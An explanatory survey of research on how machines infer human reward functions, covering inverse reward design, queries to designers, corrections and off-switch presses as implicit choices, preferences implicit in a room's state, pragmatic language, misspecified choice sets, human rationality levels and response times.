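A machine can learn a lot by asking about poor options, as a simple count shows. Suppose Alice never errs and could write ten reward functions, each leading to different behaviour. If she names only the best, there are ten possible answers, so the machine gains at most 3.3 bits of information, and asking her again would add almost nothing. If she compares them in pairs until she has ranked them all, there are 3,628,800 possible rankings, so it gains up to 21.8 bits.

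The method uses two kinds of question. A discrete query asks Alice to choose from a short list of reward functions. A feature query fixes most of the weights and asks her to set the rest, perhaps with sliders that show how the behaviour changes. In both cases the system looks for the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her goal were known. It therefore tends to avoid questions that she would answer more or less at random.

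The tests used simulated designers on two tasks with 20 features each, flight shopping and navigation among hot and cold objects. They measured regret, which is how far behaviour falls short of the best possible under the intended reward, in environments the system had not seen. Small queries chosen at random overtook ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, although larger queries did better at the start. Choosing questions for their information gain improved results considerably.

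In another test, the intended reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for interactions between features, but the questions offered only linear rewards. The system still learned well if its candidates for the intended reward included quadratic ones. When it wrongly assumed that the intended reward was linear, its uncertainty became very low but it performed badly. A system that asks questions only until its uncertainty is low would have stopped at that point.

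The simulated designers also followed the same noisy-choice model that the system assumed, with the same β of 0.5. Real people may find it hard to choose between two bad reward functions, and the researchers had no data on this. The system also can't learn anything about lava from such questions if the training map has none.

### Choosing better environments

A single reward that works in several environments is hard to write, since a change that fixes one often breaks another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* tries to avoid this problem by having designers write a separate reward for each environment. The researchers tested this approach with 30 online participants in grid worlds and 60 who tuned the movements of a simulated robot arm near a person and a vase. Compared with writing one reward for all the environments, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on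 average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it as much easier.

Some of that gain might have come from the inference rather than the separate rewards. To check, the researchers applied similar inference to the single rewards. This improved them, but separate design still had significantly lower regret.

In follow-up studies in grid worlds, the gains were smaller: separate design reduced time by an average of 25.7% and regret by 43.6%. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains, both separate and joint design were easy, and with all five, a separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one. Participants worked faster in environments where many rewards produced the right behaviour, but those environments revealed less about the intended reward, and regret in new environments was higher.

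Participants in all these studies saw the desired route and had to find weights that reproduced it. Designers who have to decide what they want may do worse. The robot also planned using the average of the posterior, so it was not especially cautious about anything missing from the training environments.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had the machine choose the environments, which a person previously had to do. They tested this on a simulated car merging into the left lane. The designer writes a reward, and the system treats it as evidence about the intended reward, as inverse reward design does. The system then searches for the traffic scene that would reveal the most about the intended reward and shows the designer how the car would behave there. The designer revises the reward, and the process repeats.

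With simulated designers, this method led to lower regret than choosing scenes at random or by which had the most obstacles and cars nearby. Scenes that looked easy were sometimes the most useful. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who produced 36 reward designs. They counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping, and the rewards designed with the system's scenes led to the fewest. A simpler approach, which He and Dragan describe as common in industry, is to search directly for scenes that cause violations. But some of the scenes that experts rated as the worst failures involved no violation, such as one in which a car narrowly missed another.

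The method needs a simulator that can produce the relevant scenes. He and Dragan warn that unexpected failures are still possible if the real world differs drastically from the simulation.

### What followed

Researchers have since extended these ideas to other kinds of evidence and to machines already in use. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) let a learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The learner needed fewer demonstrations and performed better when the environment changed.

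In Liampas's method, the robot collects environments during use, asks about a whole batch of them, and plans cautiously until it is sure. In simulation it identified the intended reward exactly after 10 to 30 answers. With questions about a single environment, it came close after about 50 answers but never identified the reward exactly. When each new batch introduced features that the robot had never seen, it needed about 40 answers. This partly solves the lava problem, because Rob can ask about lava once he has met it. But the answers again came from a simulated person who knew the intended reward. A real designer would also have to answer each question separately for every environment in the batch, and when Liampas tried one answer per batch, the method stopped working.

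In another line of work, the agent keeps no posterior over rewards and asks for help whenever the situation is unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that trial and error is safe only if no mistake can be catastrophic, and that high-stakes systems need a supervisor they can consult. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) starts from an algorithm that works well when no catastrophe is possible. The agent takes the action that algorithm chooses if the same action is recorded for a close enough state, and asks for help otherwise. Rob would then ask about lava without considering what Alice might think of it. But he must be able to tell that lava is unfamiliar, and in the classifier condition of Lavaland, a lava cell labelled as the target would have looked familiar.

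Some recent work on reward design does not represent this uncertainty. *RDA* looks for a single best reward function, so a cautious planner would have no range of candidates to work with.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a mathematical argument against relying on a fixed reward of this kind. It proves a lower bound on the amount of information about the intended reward that a written reward must contain for a highly capable machine to pursue it safely. The designer would have to identify multiple safe outcomes, since any particular one may be unattainable. The bound is roughly the number of outcomes required multiplied by the number of bits needed to identify each one. Suppose a safe score is 0.5, a machine with an unrelated goal would score about 0.01, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits,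 while a choice between two options provides at most one bit.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of any other. This isn't true of Rob, because a single weight on lava applies to every route that crosses it. It is much harder to say how far the assumption holds for human goals in general.

The paper proposes two remedies. One is to limit the machine's capabilities. Developers of language models do this to some extent when they keep a model close to its starting point during training. The other is to keep updating the reward while the machine is in use, using feedback on its behaviour and answers to questions about outcomes it is unsure of. The theorem covers only rewards fixed in advance, and the paper does not establish when continual updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

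## How can corrections, instructions and the state of a room count as choices?

Once Rob is in use, Alice is more likely to push him aside, scold him or switch him off than to write him a new reward function. Jeon and colleagues argue that Rob can learn from all of these in the same way, because each is a choice from a set of things she could have done. They call this approach reward-rational implicit choice.

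Treating corrections, instructions and the state of a room as choices requires a choice set and a grounding. The choice set contains the options the person had, even if nobody listed them. The grounding is a rule that maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. Rob needs it because a reward function scores trajectories, and a shove or a sentence isn't a trajectory. The noisy-choice formula then applies as before, using the reward of the behaviour each option stands for, or the average reward if an option could stand for several trajectories.

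Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot has to get past a rug to reach a goal. The reward has separate weights for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal.

| Feedback | What Alice does | What else she could have done | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the route round the rug over the route across it | Pick the other route | The route she picked |
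| Demonstration | Shows a route round the rug | Show any other route | The route she showed |
| Correction | Pushes the robot off the rug | Push it anywhere else, or not at all | The robot's route, bent to pass through the new point |
| Off | Switches the robot off at the edge of the rug | Leave it running | The route so far, then standing still |
| Instruction | Tells it to avoid the rug | Give any other instruction | Any route that stays off the rug |
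| Proxy reward | Writes a penalty for the rug | Write any other reward function | What the robot does in training under that function |
| Praise or blame | Blames it for crossing the rug | Praise it | The route she had expected |
| State of the room | Leaves the rug clean | Leave the room in any other state | Any past behaviour that ends in this state |

The proxy reward row describes inverse reward design. Substituting the row's choice set and grounding into the formula gives exactly the likelihood that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use.

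Some of the other groundings are less obvious. A push moves the robot at only one moment, so the grounding spreads the change smoothly along the rest of the route while keeping both ends fixed. Every corrected route therefore still reaches the goal, so a push gives no evidence of how much Alice values getting there. A demonstration does, because she could have shown a route that stopped short. People judge a robot against what they expected of it, so the formula for blame compares the robot's route with the one Alice had in mind instead of treating blame as a low score.

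In a comparison, Rob knows the choice set because he showed Alice both routes. In most other rows he has to guess it. An implicit set lets Alice search through far more options than anyone could show her, but Rob may be wrong about which ones she considered.

The common formula also lets Rob combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A proxy reward that worked in two training scenes left many candidate rewards possible, and some of these led to bad movements in two other scenes. When the researchers added one improved trajectory and one comparison as evidence, every remaining candidate produced the right movement in all four scenes.

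### Choosing how to respond

Multiplying likelihoods assumes that Alice's choices are independent once her goal is fixed. This makes sense if researchers decide which kind of feedback she gives. If Alice decides, her decision, which Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice, is also evidence about her goal. For example, switching Rob off when she could have pushed him suggests that no push would have been good enough.

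In this model, Alice chooses her feedback in two stages. She first picks a type of feedback, and the probability that she picks a given type depends on the average reward of the behaviour it would produce. She then picks a particular push or instruction of that type. Each stage has its own rationality coefficient, since someone may know that a push is the right feedback and still push clumsily.

The researchers tested this with simulated people in a grid world with lava. On one map, every possible correction led through the lava, so the best response was to switch the robot off. A robot that took the meta-choice into account became surer that lava was bad than one that considered only the choice between "off" and doing nothing. On another map, correcting the robot was best, and the robot could infer that reaching the goal mattered because the person hadn't switched it off. The advantage of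 accounting for the meta-choice grew as the simulated people became better at picking the type of feedback.

But assuming a meta-choice is risky. When simulated people picked the type of feedback at random, a robot that assumed they had picked it for a reason formed badly distorted beliefs and had high regret. Real people may also press the off button just because it is the closest option.

### The state of a room

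Even if Rob has never seen Alice do anything, she may have left evidence of what she wants before he arrived. Suppose she has crossed a room with a vase in it five times. On each crossing, she has a 50% chance of knocking the vase over if she doesn't care about it and a 5% chance if she does. Rob finds it intact. The probability of that is 3% if she doesn't care and 77% if she does, so starting from even odds he becomes 96% sure that she cares.

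Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. For each set of candidate weights, it adds up the probabilities of all the past trajectories that could have led to the present state. It then looks for the weights that make this state most probable. (The corresponding row of Jeon and colleagues' table is a slight variant, which averages the rewards of the possible pasts instead of adding up their probabilities.)

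Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small grid worlds, where the robot added the inferred weights to an incomplete written reward. They compared it with two simpler ways of avoiding side effects: penalising any change in the room's features, and penalising actions that make some states harder to reach.

All three methods saved a vase in the robot's way. But in a room with a moving toy train, the penalty for change led the robot to break the train immediately, because that kept the train's location from changing. In another room, the written reward was zero and the only clue was a basket with two apples near some apple trees. Only the new algorithm got the robot to harvest apples. The new algorithm was also the only one that kept a battery-powered train running when the written reward didn't mention the train. One of the two batteries was already missing, so the algorithm inferred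 that using them was acceptable, whereas the other methods treated that as a side effect to avoid.

The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gave it almost no weight and the robot broke it. The algorithm did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting position, because it then included routes on which she could have broken the vase.

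The algorithm also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If Rob thought she had crossed the room only once, the intact vase would make him just 66% sure that she cared about it. Overestimating the time strengthens inferences about what to avoid but weakens inferences about what to do. For example, if Rob wrongly thinks Alice took a hundred steps to pick two apples, he will infer that she isn't very interested in apples.

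These tests relied on features chosen by hand and on complete knowledge of how each world worked. The algorithm also had to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in a tiny world. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) sampled possible pasts instead. They trained neural networks to run a simulation backwards by predicting which action had probably just happened and what state came before it. From that earlier state, the simulation runs forwards under the current guess at the reward. Suppose the guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. The forward run breaks it, but the backward run, which started from an intact vase, does not. The algorithm therefore lowers the reward for broken vases, and repeats these steps until the two runs match.

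Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies, using states sampled from machines already trained on the true reward. From a single snapshot of a running "cheetah", the method produced a runner that scored 4,591, compared with 13,236 for the one trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which only rewards similarity to the snapshot, scored 6,466. For running backwards, the simpler method scored 12,443, compared with 5,730 for the more complex one. A snapshot includes speeds as well as positions, so it almost completely specifies running.

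Simulating the past helped more with harder skills. On a pendulum-balancing task, it scored about 300 out of 1,000, while the simpler method scored 6. It also learned from one snapshot to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. The simpler method produced nothing like the original skill. However, the researchers had to judge the cheetah results mainly by watching videos.

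Some preferences leave no trace of this kind. Lindner and colleagues point out that a messy room doesn't show how clean Bob would like it to be, because he may have been too busy to tidy it. Most rooms also reflect the choices of several people who got in each other's way, but the algorithm assumes only one person. Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did nothing to put it there, so an algorithm that infers preferences from the results of human effort would miss this one.

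### Why the speaker said this and not something else

If Alice tells Rob not to go into the water, he could obey by never moving. But if she had wanted that, she would have told him to stay where he was. Cognitive scientists study this kind of inference with the rational speech acts model. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the model with an example in which Alice says she ate some of the cookies, and a listener, Bob, takes her to mean that she didn't eat them all.

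A small calculation can show the model's three layers. Suppose Bob initially thinks Alice is equally likely to have eaten part or all of the food on the plate.

1. A literal listener uses only dictionary meanings. "All" rules out part of the plate, but "some" fits both cases, so each keeps a probability of 50%.
2. A speaker picks words according to how much probability they would lead the literal listener to give the truth. If Alice ate part of the plate, she says "some". If she ate all of it, "all" gives the truth a probability of 100% and "some" gives it 50%, so at β = 1 she says "all" two times out of three.
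3. A pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker. Bob hears "some", which has a probability of 1 if she ate part of the plate and 1/3 if she ate all of it. He concludes with 75% confidence that she left some. At β = 3, his confidence would be 90%.

Jeon and colleagues describe their instruction row as equivalent to this model. The two have the same structure, but the speaker in the standard model wants the listener to believe the truth, while the speaker in theirs wants the robot to behave well.

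Sumers and colleagues also assume that speakers care about what the listener will do. In their task, a guide tells a tourist how to choose mushrooms, whose value depends on their colour and pattern. The guide can instruct the tourist, for example to take the spotted red mushroom, or describe what a feature is worth, for example that blue is worth −2. The horizon is the number of patches the tourist will visit with this advice. The guide knows only what is growing in the first one. If the horizon is four, the value of an utterance is a quarter of the reward it brings in that patch plus three quarters of the reward it brings in an average patch.

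An instruction works perfectly in the first patch but is useless in patches without that mushroom. A description is useful in any patch with a blue mushroom. In simulations, instructions therefore worked better over short horizons and descriptions over longer ones.

The researchers then recruited 119 people online, of whom 99 passed the checks. Each advised 28 tourists who would visit one, two or four patches, choosing from 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. As predicted, they favoured instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions otherwise.

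A literal listener who followed this advice would earn an average of 0.79 per future patch. A pragmatic listener would earn 0.93 if they knew the guide's horizon and 0.94 if they had to infer it from the advice. Two pragmatic listeners who assumed a fixed horizon would earn 0.83 and 0.91. Most of the gain came from instructions, because a pragmatic listener can work out the guide's values from the mushroom they recommend. However, the researchers set β to the value that worked best for the two highest-scoring listeners, which gives those listeners a slight advantage.

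The guides departed from the model in one respect. A speaker who cares only about the tourist's rewards should sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. The guides regularly chose the true statement instead, even though it would earn the tourist less reward. A listener who expected honesty could therefore have learned more from them.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, show that a pragmatic listener who knows the speaker's horizon (how far ahead the speaker is thinking) is in effect doing inverse reward design, with a sentence as the proxy reward. Speech has an advantage over a written reward because people can talk about things that aren't there. Rob learns nothing from a written penalty for lava if the training map has no lava, but if Alice tells him that lava is bad and he knows she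 is thinking of places he will visit later, he can treat what she says as evidence.

Real requests often mix instruction and description. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" is pointing to one flight on the screen and probably also showing that they like the airline. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) presents a listener model that allows for both. In the model, the probability of an utterance depends half on which flight the speaker wants now and half on the speaker's general preferences.

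Lin and colleagues paired online workers in a booking game. One player received preferences over eight features, such as airline and price, and described the best of three flights in free text. The other tried to book that flight, and could earn more by learning the preferences well enough to stop asking. The pairs produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. The researchers tested their listener on the 91 games in which the players communicated best, by checking how often it could then pick the right flight from new sets of three.

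| What the listener learns from | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words point to | 52.8% |
| Only what the words say about preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Whichever of the two works better, chosen with hindsight | 62.9% |

Guessing would score about 33%, and a listener that knew three of the eight preferences perfectly would score 60.2%. The flight therefore added little information about preferences beyond what the words gave. It helped more as a game went on, because speakers kept mentioning the same strong preferences, while each new flight gave some information about all eight features. The hindsight row shows that listeners could gain more by working out which kind of utterance they have heard. The test may overstate how well all the listeners do, since it left out the games in which people had trouble understanding each other.

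### When the person had other options in mind

All these methods depend on a guess about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper, bigger bag beside it. A robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

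Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grid worlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set, and a robot interpreted that route as a choice from a different set. They measured how much worse the robot then performed than it would have if it had known the person's real options.

The average loss was close to zero when both sets contained the best route. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's routes plus a better one. It rose to 2.06 when the robot's set contained a better route but lacked some of the person's routes. In a typical run the mistake made no difference, but the worst loss was 24.7.

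Losses can be this large because the person's choice may be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose Alice knows of only two routes, both ten steps long, and picks the one that crosses three cells of lava over the one that crosses four. If Rob's list contains her route and two shorter ones with less lava, he will infer that she prefers longer routes with more lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set, which makes this reversal less likely. But one of their experiments shows that a large set can also do harm. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end". The robot's larger set also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Because the person hadn't chosen that route, the robot formed a very inaccurate belief about the reward, with a loss of 0.67.

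If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list of options, the robot can at least detect that the list is wrong and switch to a safe default. It gets no such signal when the list includes options the person never considered.

### Acting or teaching

Rob can also know all of Alice's options and still misjudge what she was trying to do. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot watching a person who can walk on a pavement or the grass beside it. If walking on the grass is allowed, she is equally likely to take either when she is just going somewhere, but she will choose the grass when she is teaching the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, she keeps to the pavement in both cases.

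Suppose the robot is 50% sure that grass is forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. It becomes 67% sure if it assumes she is just walking, and certain if it assumes she is teaching. The robot therefore learns too little if it mistakes a teacher for an ordinary walker, while the opposite mistake can make it certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where person and robot share the same payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes the person isn't teaching does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the person is. When the person isn't teaching, no robot does better than one that assumes so. That same robot does at least as well when the person is teaching, because otherwise there would be no point in teaching.

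They then used data from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants, who walked across grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants scored points only for their own walk. Others knew that a learner would study their walk and that they would also receive the learner's points. The robot that expected teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the theory predicts. But with people who were trying to teach, it did no better than the robot that didn't expect teaching.

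One reason is that people who set out to teach don't always behave as the teaching model predicts. It fit better than the ordinary model for only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot built to expect teaching fell to 90%, which was still higher than the other robot's. Real people must therefore have departed from the model in further ways.

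Giving the robot a mixed model did not improve its guesses about the reward, even though that model predicted people's steps much better. Those guesses depend on how the probability of the same step differs between possible goals, and a model can predict most steps well but still get those differences wrong.

Sumers and colleagues had more success with a similar remedy. Their listener that inferred the guide's horizon did better than either listener that assumed one, perhaps because it had better evidence to work from. A guide who gives a description instead of an instruction is probably thinking beyond the first patch, but a person walking along the pavement looks the same whether or not they are trying to teach.

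## How much does one action reveal about what a person wants?

Suppose eight reward functions fit everything Rob knows about Alice, and he thinks they are equally likely. He needs three bits of information to find the right one, because each bit halves the list. The number of bits he can get from one of her actions depends partly on how many options she has.

A choice can't provide more information than its entropy, which is at most log₂ n bits for n options. The most a choice can provide is therefore 1 bit for a comparison between two options, 3 bits for a demonstration chosen from 8 routes, and about 10 bits for one chosen from 1,000 routes.

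A choice reaches this ceiling only if every option is equally likely in advance and Alice's goal completely determines which one she picks. If the same route is best under seven of Rob's eight candidates, a demonstration provides 0.54 bits on average, even if she never makes a mistake. If the same route is best under all eight, the demonstration provides nothing, as happened when the fence blocked the lawn.

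Alice's mistakes further reduce how much her choice reveals. If half the candidates favour A and half favour B, all by the same margin, the information gain from comparing A and B is 1 bit minus the entropy of her error rate.

| β × reward gap | Chance that Alice picks the worse option | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 5% | 0.72 bits |
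| 5 | 0.7% | 0.94 bits |

An error rate of only 5% reduces the information in each answer by more than a quarter of a bit, because Rob can't tell which of her answers are wrong.

### Demonstrations or comparisons

The ceilings suggest that Rob should always ask for demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues tested this in eight grid worlds, four for learning and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of each cell's red, green and blue values, and the simulated people never made mistakes. The robot asked ten questions, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 intended rewards.

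Demonstrations ruled out many candidate reward functions at first and then almost none. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually ruled out more. A robot that could ask for either did better than one limited to demonstrations and needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons. The best approach was to start with demonstrations and then fine-tune with comparisons.

This happens because comparing two poor routes can distinguish between candidate reward functions that rank the same route best, as the earlier questions about poor reward functions could. When the robot should switch is less certain, because it judged each possible demonstration by its average result and each possible comparison by its worst, which put comparisons at a disadvantage.

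Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study the same reversal geometrically. With two features, each candidate reward is a point on a disc, and its coordinates are its two weights. If Alice prefers one trajectory to another and never errs, the intended weights w must satisfy

w · (features of the chosen trajectory − features of the other) ≥ 0

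This condition excludes every reward on one side of a line through the centre of the disc. Several such conditions leave a wedge. All the rewards in the wedge fit everything she has done, so its size measures how much Rob still doesn't know. If he started with all points equally likely, halving the wedge gives him one bit of information.

The behavioural equivalence class is the set of all reward functions under which a given way of behaving is optimal. Larian and colleagues extend this concept to any mixture of demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching the robot off.

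Each test used between 1 and 20 randomly drawn pieces of feedback and was repeated 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest wedge at every amount of feedback. A single demonstration makes many cuts, since Alice could have done something else at each state along the route. Comparisons began with a wide wedge and came close to demonstrations only from about 15 pieces onwards. The wedges for corrections and switching off stopped shrinking while they were still wide.

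With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least ambiguity about what the person wants, followed by corrections, demonstrations and switching off. Larian and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity than any of the other three. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, whereas a correction, for example, can only rank trajectories that start from the same place.

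Comparisons pulled ahead within ten questions in the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, but still hadn't after twenty in this one. This is probably because the robot in the earlier experiment chose questions to shrink the set of remaining candidates, whereas a random comparison often rules out none of them. In one test with lava, random comparisons did worse than random uses of the off switch. The two paths in a random pair rarely differed in how much lava they crossed, while the off switch tended to be used just before the robot entered lava.

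### When people make many mistakes

Neither of these experiments included human error. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured how much information the best possible question of each type provided at different values of β. Demonstrations provided the most information when β was high, but comparisons provided more when it was low, even though people were equally reliable at both.

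A simplified version of an example they give shows how this can happen. Rob controls the heating and lighting in Alice's room. She cares about only one of these, and Rob considers four possibilities equally likely: she wants heat, cold, bright light or darkness. Of the 44 settings, 4 are extreme (hottest, coldest, brightest and darkest) and 40 are mild, ten in each direction. An extreme setting is worth 2 if it matches what she wants and −2 if it is the opposite. A mild one is worth 1 or −1. Settings for the thing she doesn't care about are worth 0.

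Rob can ask Alice to choose any of the 44 settings, or he can ask whether she prefers the hottest or the brightest.

| β | Information from a free choice of setting | Information from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 1 | 0.42 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 1.24 bits | 0.87 bits |

At β = 0.5, Alice picks a mild setting 89% of the time, mainly because there are so many of them, and a mild setting is weak evidence of what she wants. The comparison excludes those settings. At β = 2, she chooses reliably enough that her choice from the longer menu reveals more. In the version that Ghosal and colleagues analyse, the crossover also comes at a β of about 1. If Alice might care about any of twenty things, comparisons look worse, because most would be about things that don't matter to her.

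Rob also has to assume a value for β, and many researchers set it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues compared this default with a value fitted to 20 earlier pieces of feedback on tasks where the intended reward was known. The fitted value led to much better behaviour when simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, and the default did little harm when they were more reliable.

Suppose Alice slips and picks an option that is two units worse than the alternative under her intended reward. If Rob assumes β = 1, that choice has a probability of 12% under her intended reward, so he still considers that reward a real possibility. If he assumes β = 5, the probability is 0.005%, and he nearly rules out her intended reward after a single slip. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing β too low rather than too high when in doubt.

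They also argue, too strongly, that a low guess is safe with someone who never errs because the intended reward is always among the most likely explanations. Suppose A beats B by one unit under the intended reward and by three units under another candidate. At β = 1, Alice's choice of A has a probability of 73% under the first and 95% under the second, so the wrong candidate explains her choice better. The simulations are consistent with this. When the assumed β was too low, the robot behaved about as well, but its estimates of the weights were less accurate.

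In a small user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. People could take as long as they liked over the comparisons. Fitting β to each type of feedback significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people already answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the robot could choose which type of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001), because β affects both the choice of question and the interpretation of the answer. However, the researchers told participants which reward function to follow, and it is harder to measure the reliability of people pursuing their own goals.

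### Why mistakes can be informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a person who never makes mistakes isn't always the best one to learn from, because their choices reveal which option is better but not how much better.

Suppose Rob knows that Alice prefers the path to the lawn, but not whether she prefers it by one unit or by three. If she never errs, she takes the path every day and he learns nothing more. If β is 1, she takes it on 73% of days when the gap is one unit and 95% when it is three. Rob then learns 0.07 bits per day on average, and after a month or two he will be nearly certain which gap is right. But he needs to know β from another source, because he can infer only the product of β and the gap from her choices.

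Systematic biases can also make a person's actions more informative about what they want. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four candidate rewards that weighted speed and other features differently. Identifying the right reward takes two bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four rewards, and this behavior provided 0.006 bits. A driver who planned three steps ahead did the same if speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. This driver's behavior provided about 1.0 bits, and the behavior of one who planned five steps ahead provided about 0.8.

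The researchers found similar effects in 20 small random worlds, where they tested eight kinds of departure from perfect choice, including optimism and overestimating one's control over events. Seven of the eight led to better inference than perfect choice did, at least at some strengths. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

These gains depend on the robot knowing about the bias. When it treated biased behaviour as ordinary noise, it could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the behaviour. A short-sighted person who heads for a small reward nearby may have overlooked a larger one further away, like the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts. The robot often did better than treating the bias as noise if it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength.

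Fitting β can reduce the error caused by a bias without any model of that bias. In one test by Ghosal and colleagues, simulated people were short-sighted and also judged an experience largely by its best moment. The robot's regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted one, and 0.05 with a perfect model of both biases. But fitting β made no difference when the bias was optimism. All of this evidence on biases comes from simulated people with one or two known biases each, whereas real people have many at once.

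### Decisions made under uncertainty

People can also reveal more about what they want when they decide without all the facts. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a heart attack incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c and not treating has an expected loss of q × (1 − c). Treating is therefore the better choice when q is greater than c.

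Suppose the doctor treats a patient with a 15% probability of a heart attack and sends home one with an 8% probability. Then c lies between 0.08 and 0.15, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack roughly 6 to 12 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient obviously is or isn't having a heart attack, any doctor who prefers right decisions to wrong ones will act the same way, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no amount of such data can determine c.

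They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To estimate c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, an observer needs at most

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε) decisions

where p measures how common borderline cases are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are ten times rarer, the number rises to 738. An observer who could choose the patients would need far fewer, because each decision could halve the remaining range and so provide a full bit.

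The doctor doesn't have to be perfect. If she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, essentially the same formula applies. If the observer doesn't know which information she ignores, he can still work out c under some further conditions, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

The method assumes that the observer knows each patient's probability of a heart attack, given the information available to the doctor. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people minimise their expected loss, and acknowledge that real people often don't. A doctor who exaggerates small probabilities would seem to care more about missed heart attacks than she really does.

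### How long people take

Noisy choices make it hard to tell even which option someone prefers. If Alice picks A 60% of the time, she may prefer A, or her errors may favour A more often than B. Economists usually assume a particular pattern of noise to settle this. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can replace that assumption. If the times meet a certain condition, which standard models in economics and psychology satisfy, the choices reveal the preference whatever the pattern of noise.

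The drift-diffusion model from psychology explains why time is informative. It describes a decision as a random walk that drifts towards the better option. The person decides when the walk has moved a distance b in either direction. If the drift v equals the difference in reward, then

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = b × tanh(bv) / v

The first line is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with 2b in place of β. The second line means that people decide faster when the difference, v, is larger. With b = 1, someone picks the better option 99.8% of the time when v is 3 and almost always when v is 6. Their choices hardly distinguish the two values of v, but their average decision time falls from 0.33 to 0.17.

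*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times add the most information when preferences are strong. Using response times improved a learning algorithm's results on each of three real datasets.

Response times can also help when the choices come from many people. Suppose three people each prefer answer A to answer B by 0.5, and a fourth prefers B by 3. On average, B is better by 0.375. But with b = 1 the group picks A 55% of the time, so an observer who sees only the pooled choices will conclude that A is better. Response times would show that the fourth person's preference is stronger, because that person takes about a third as long to choose as the others.

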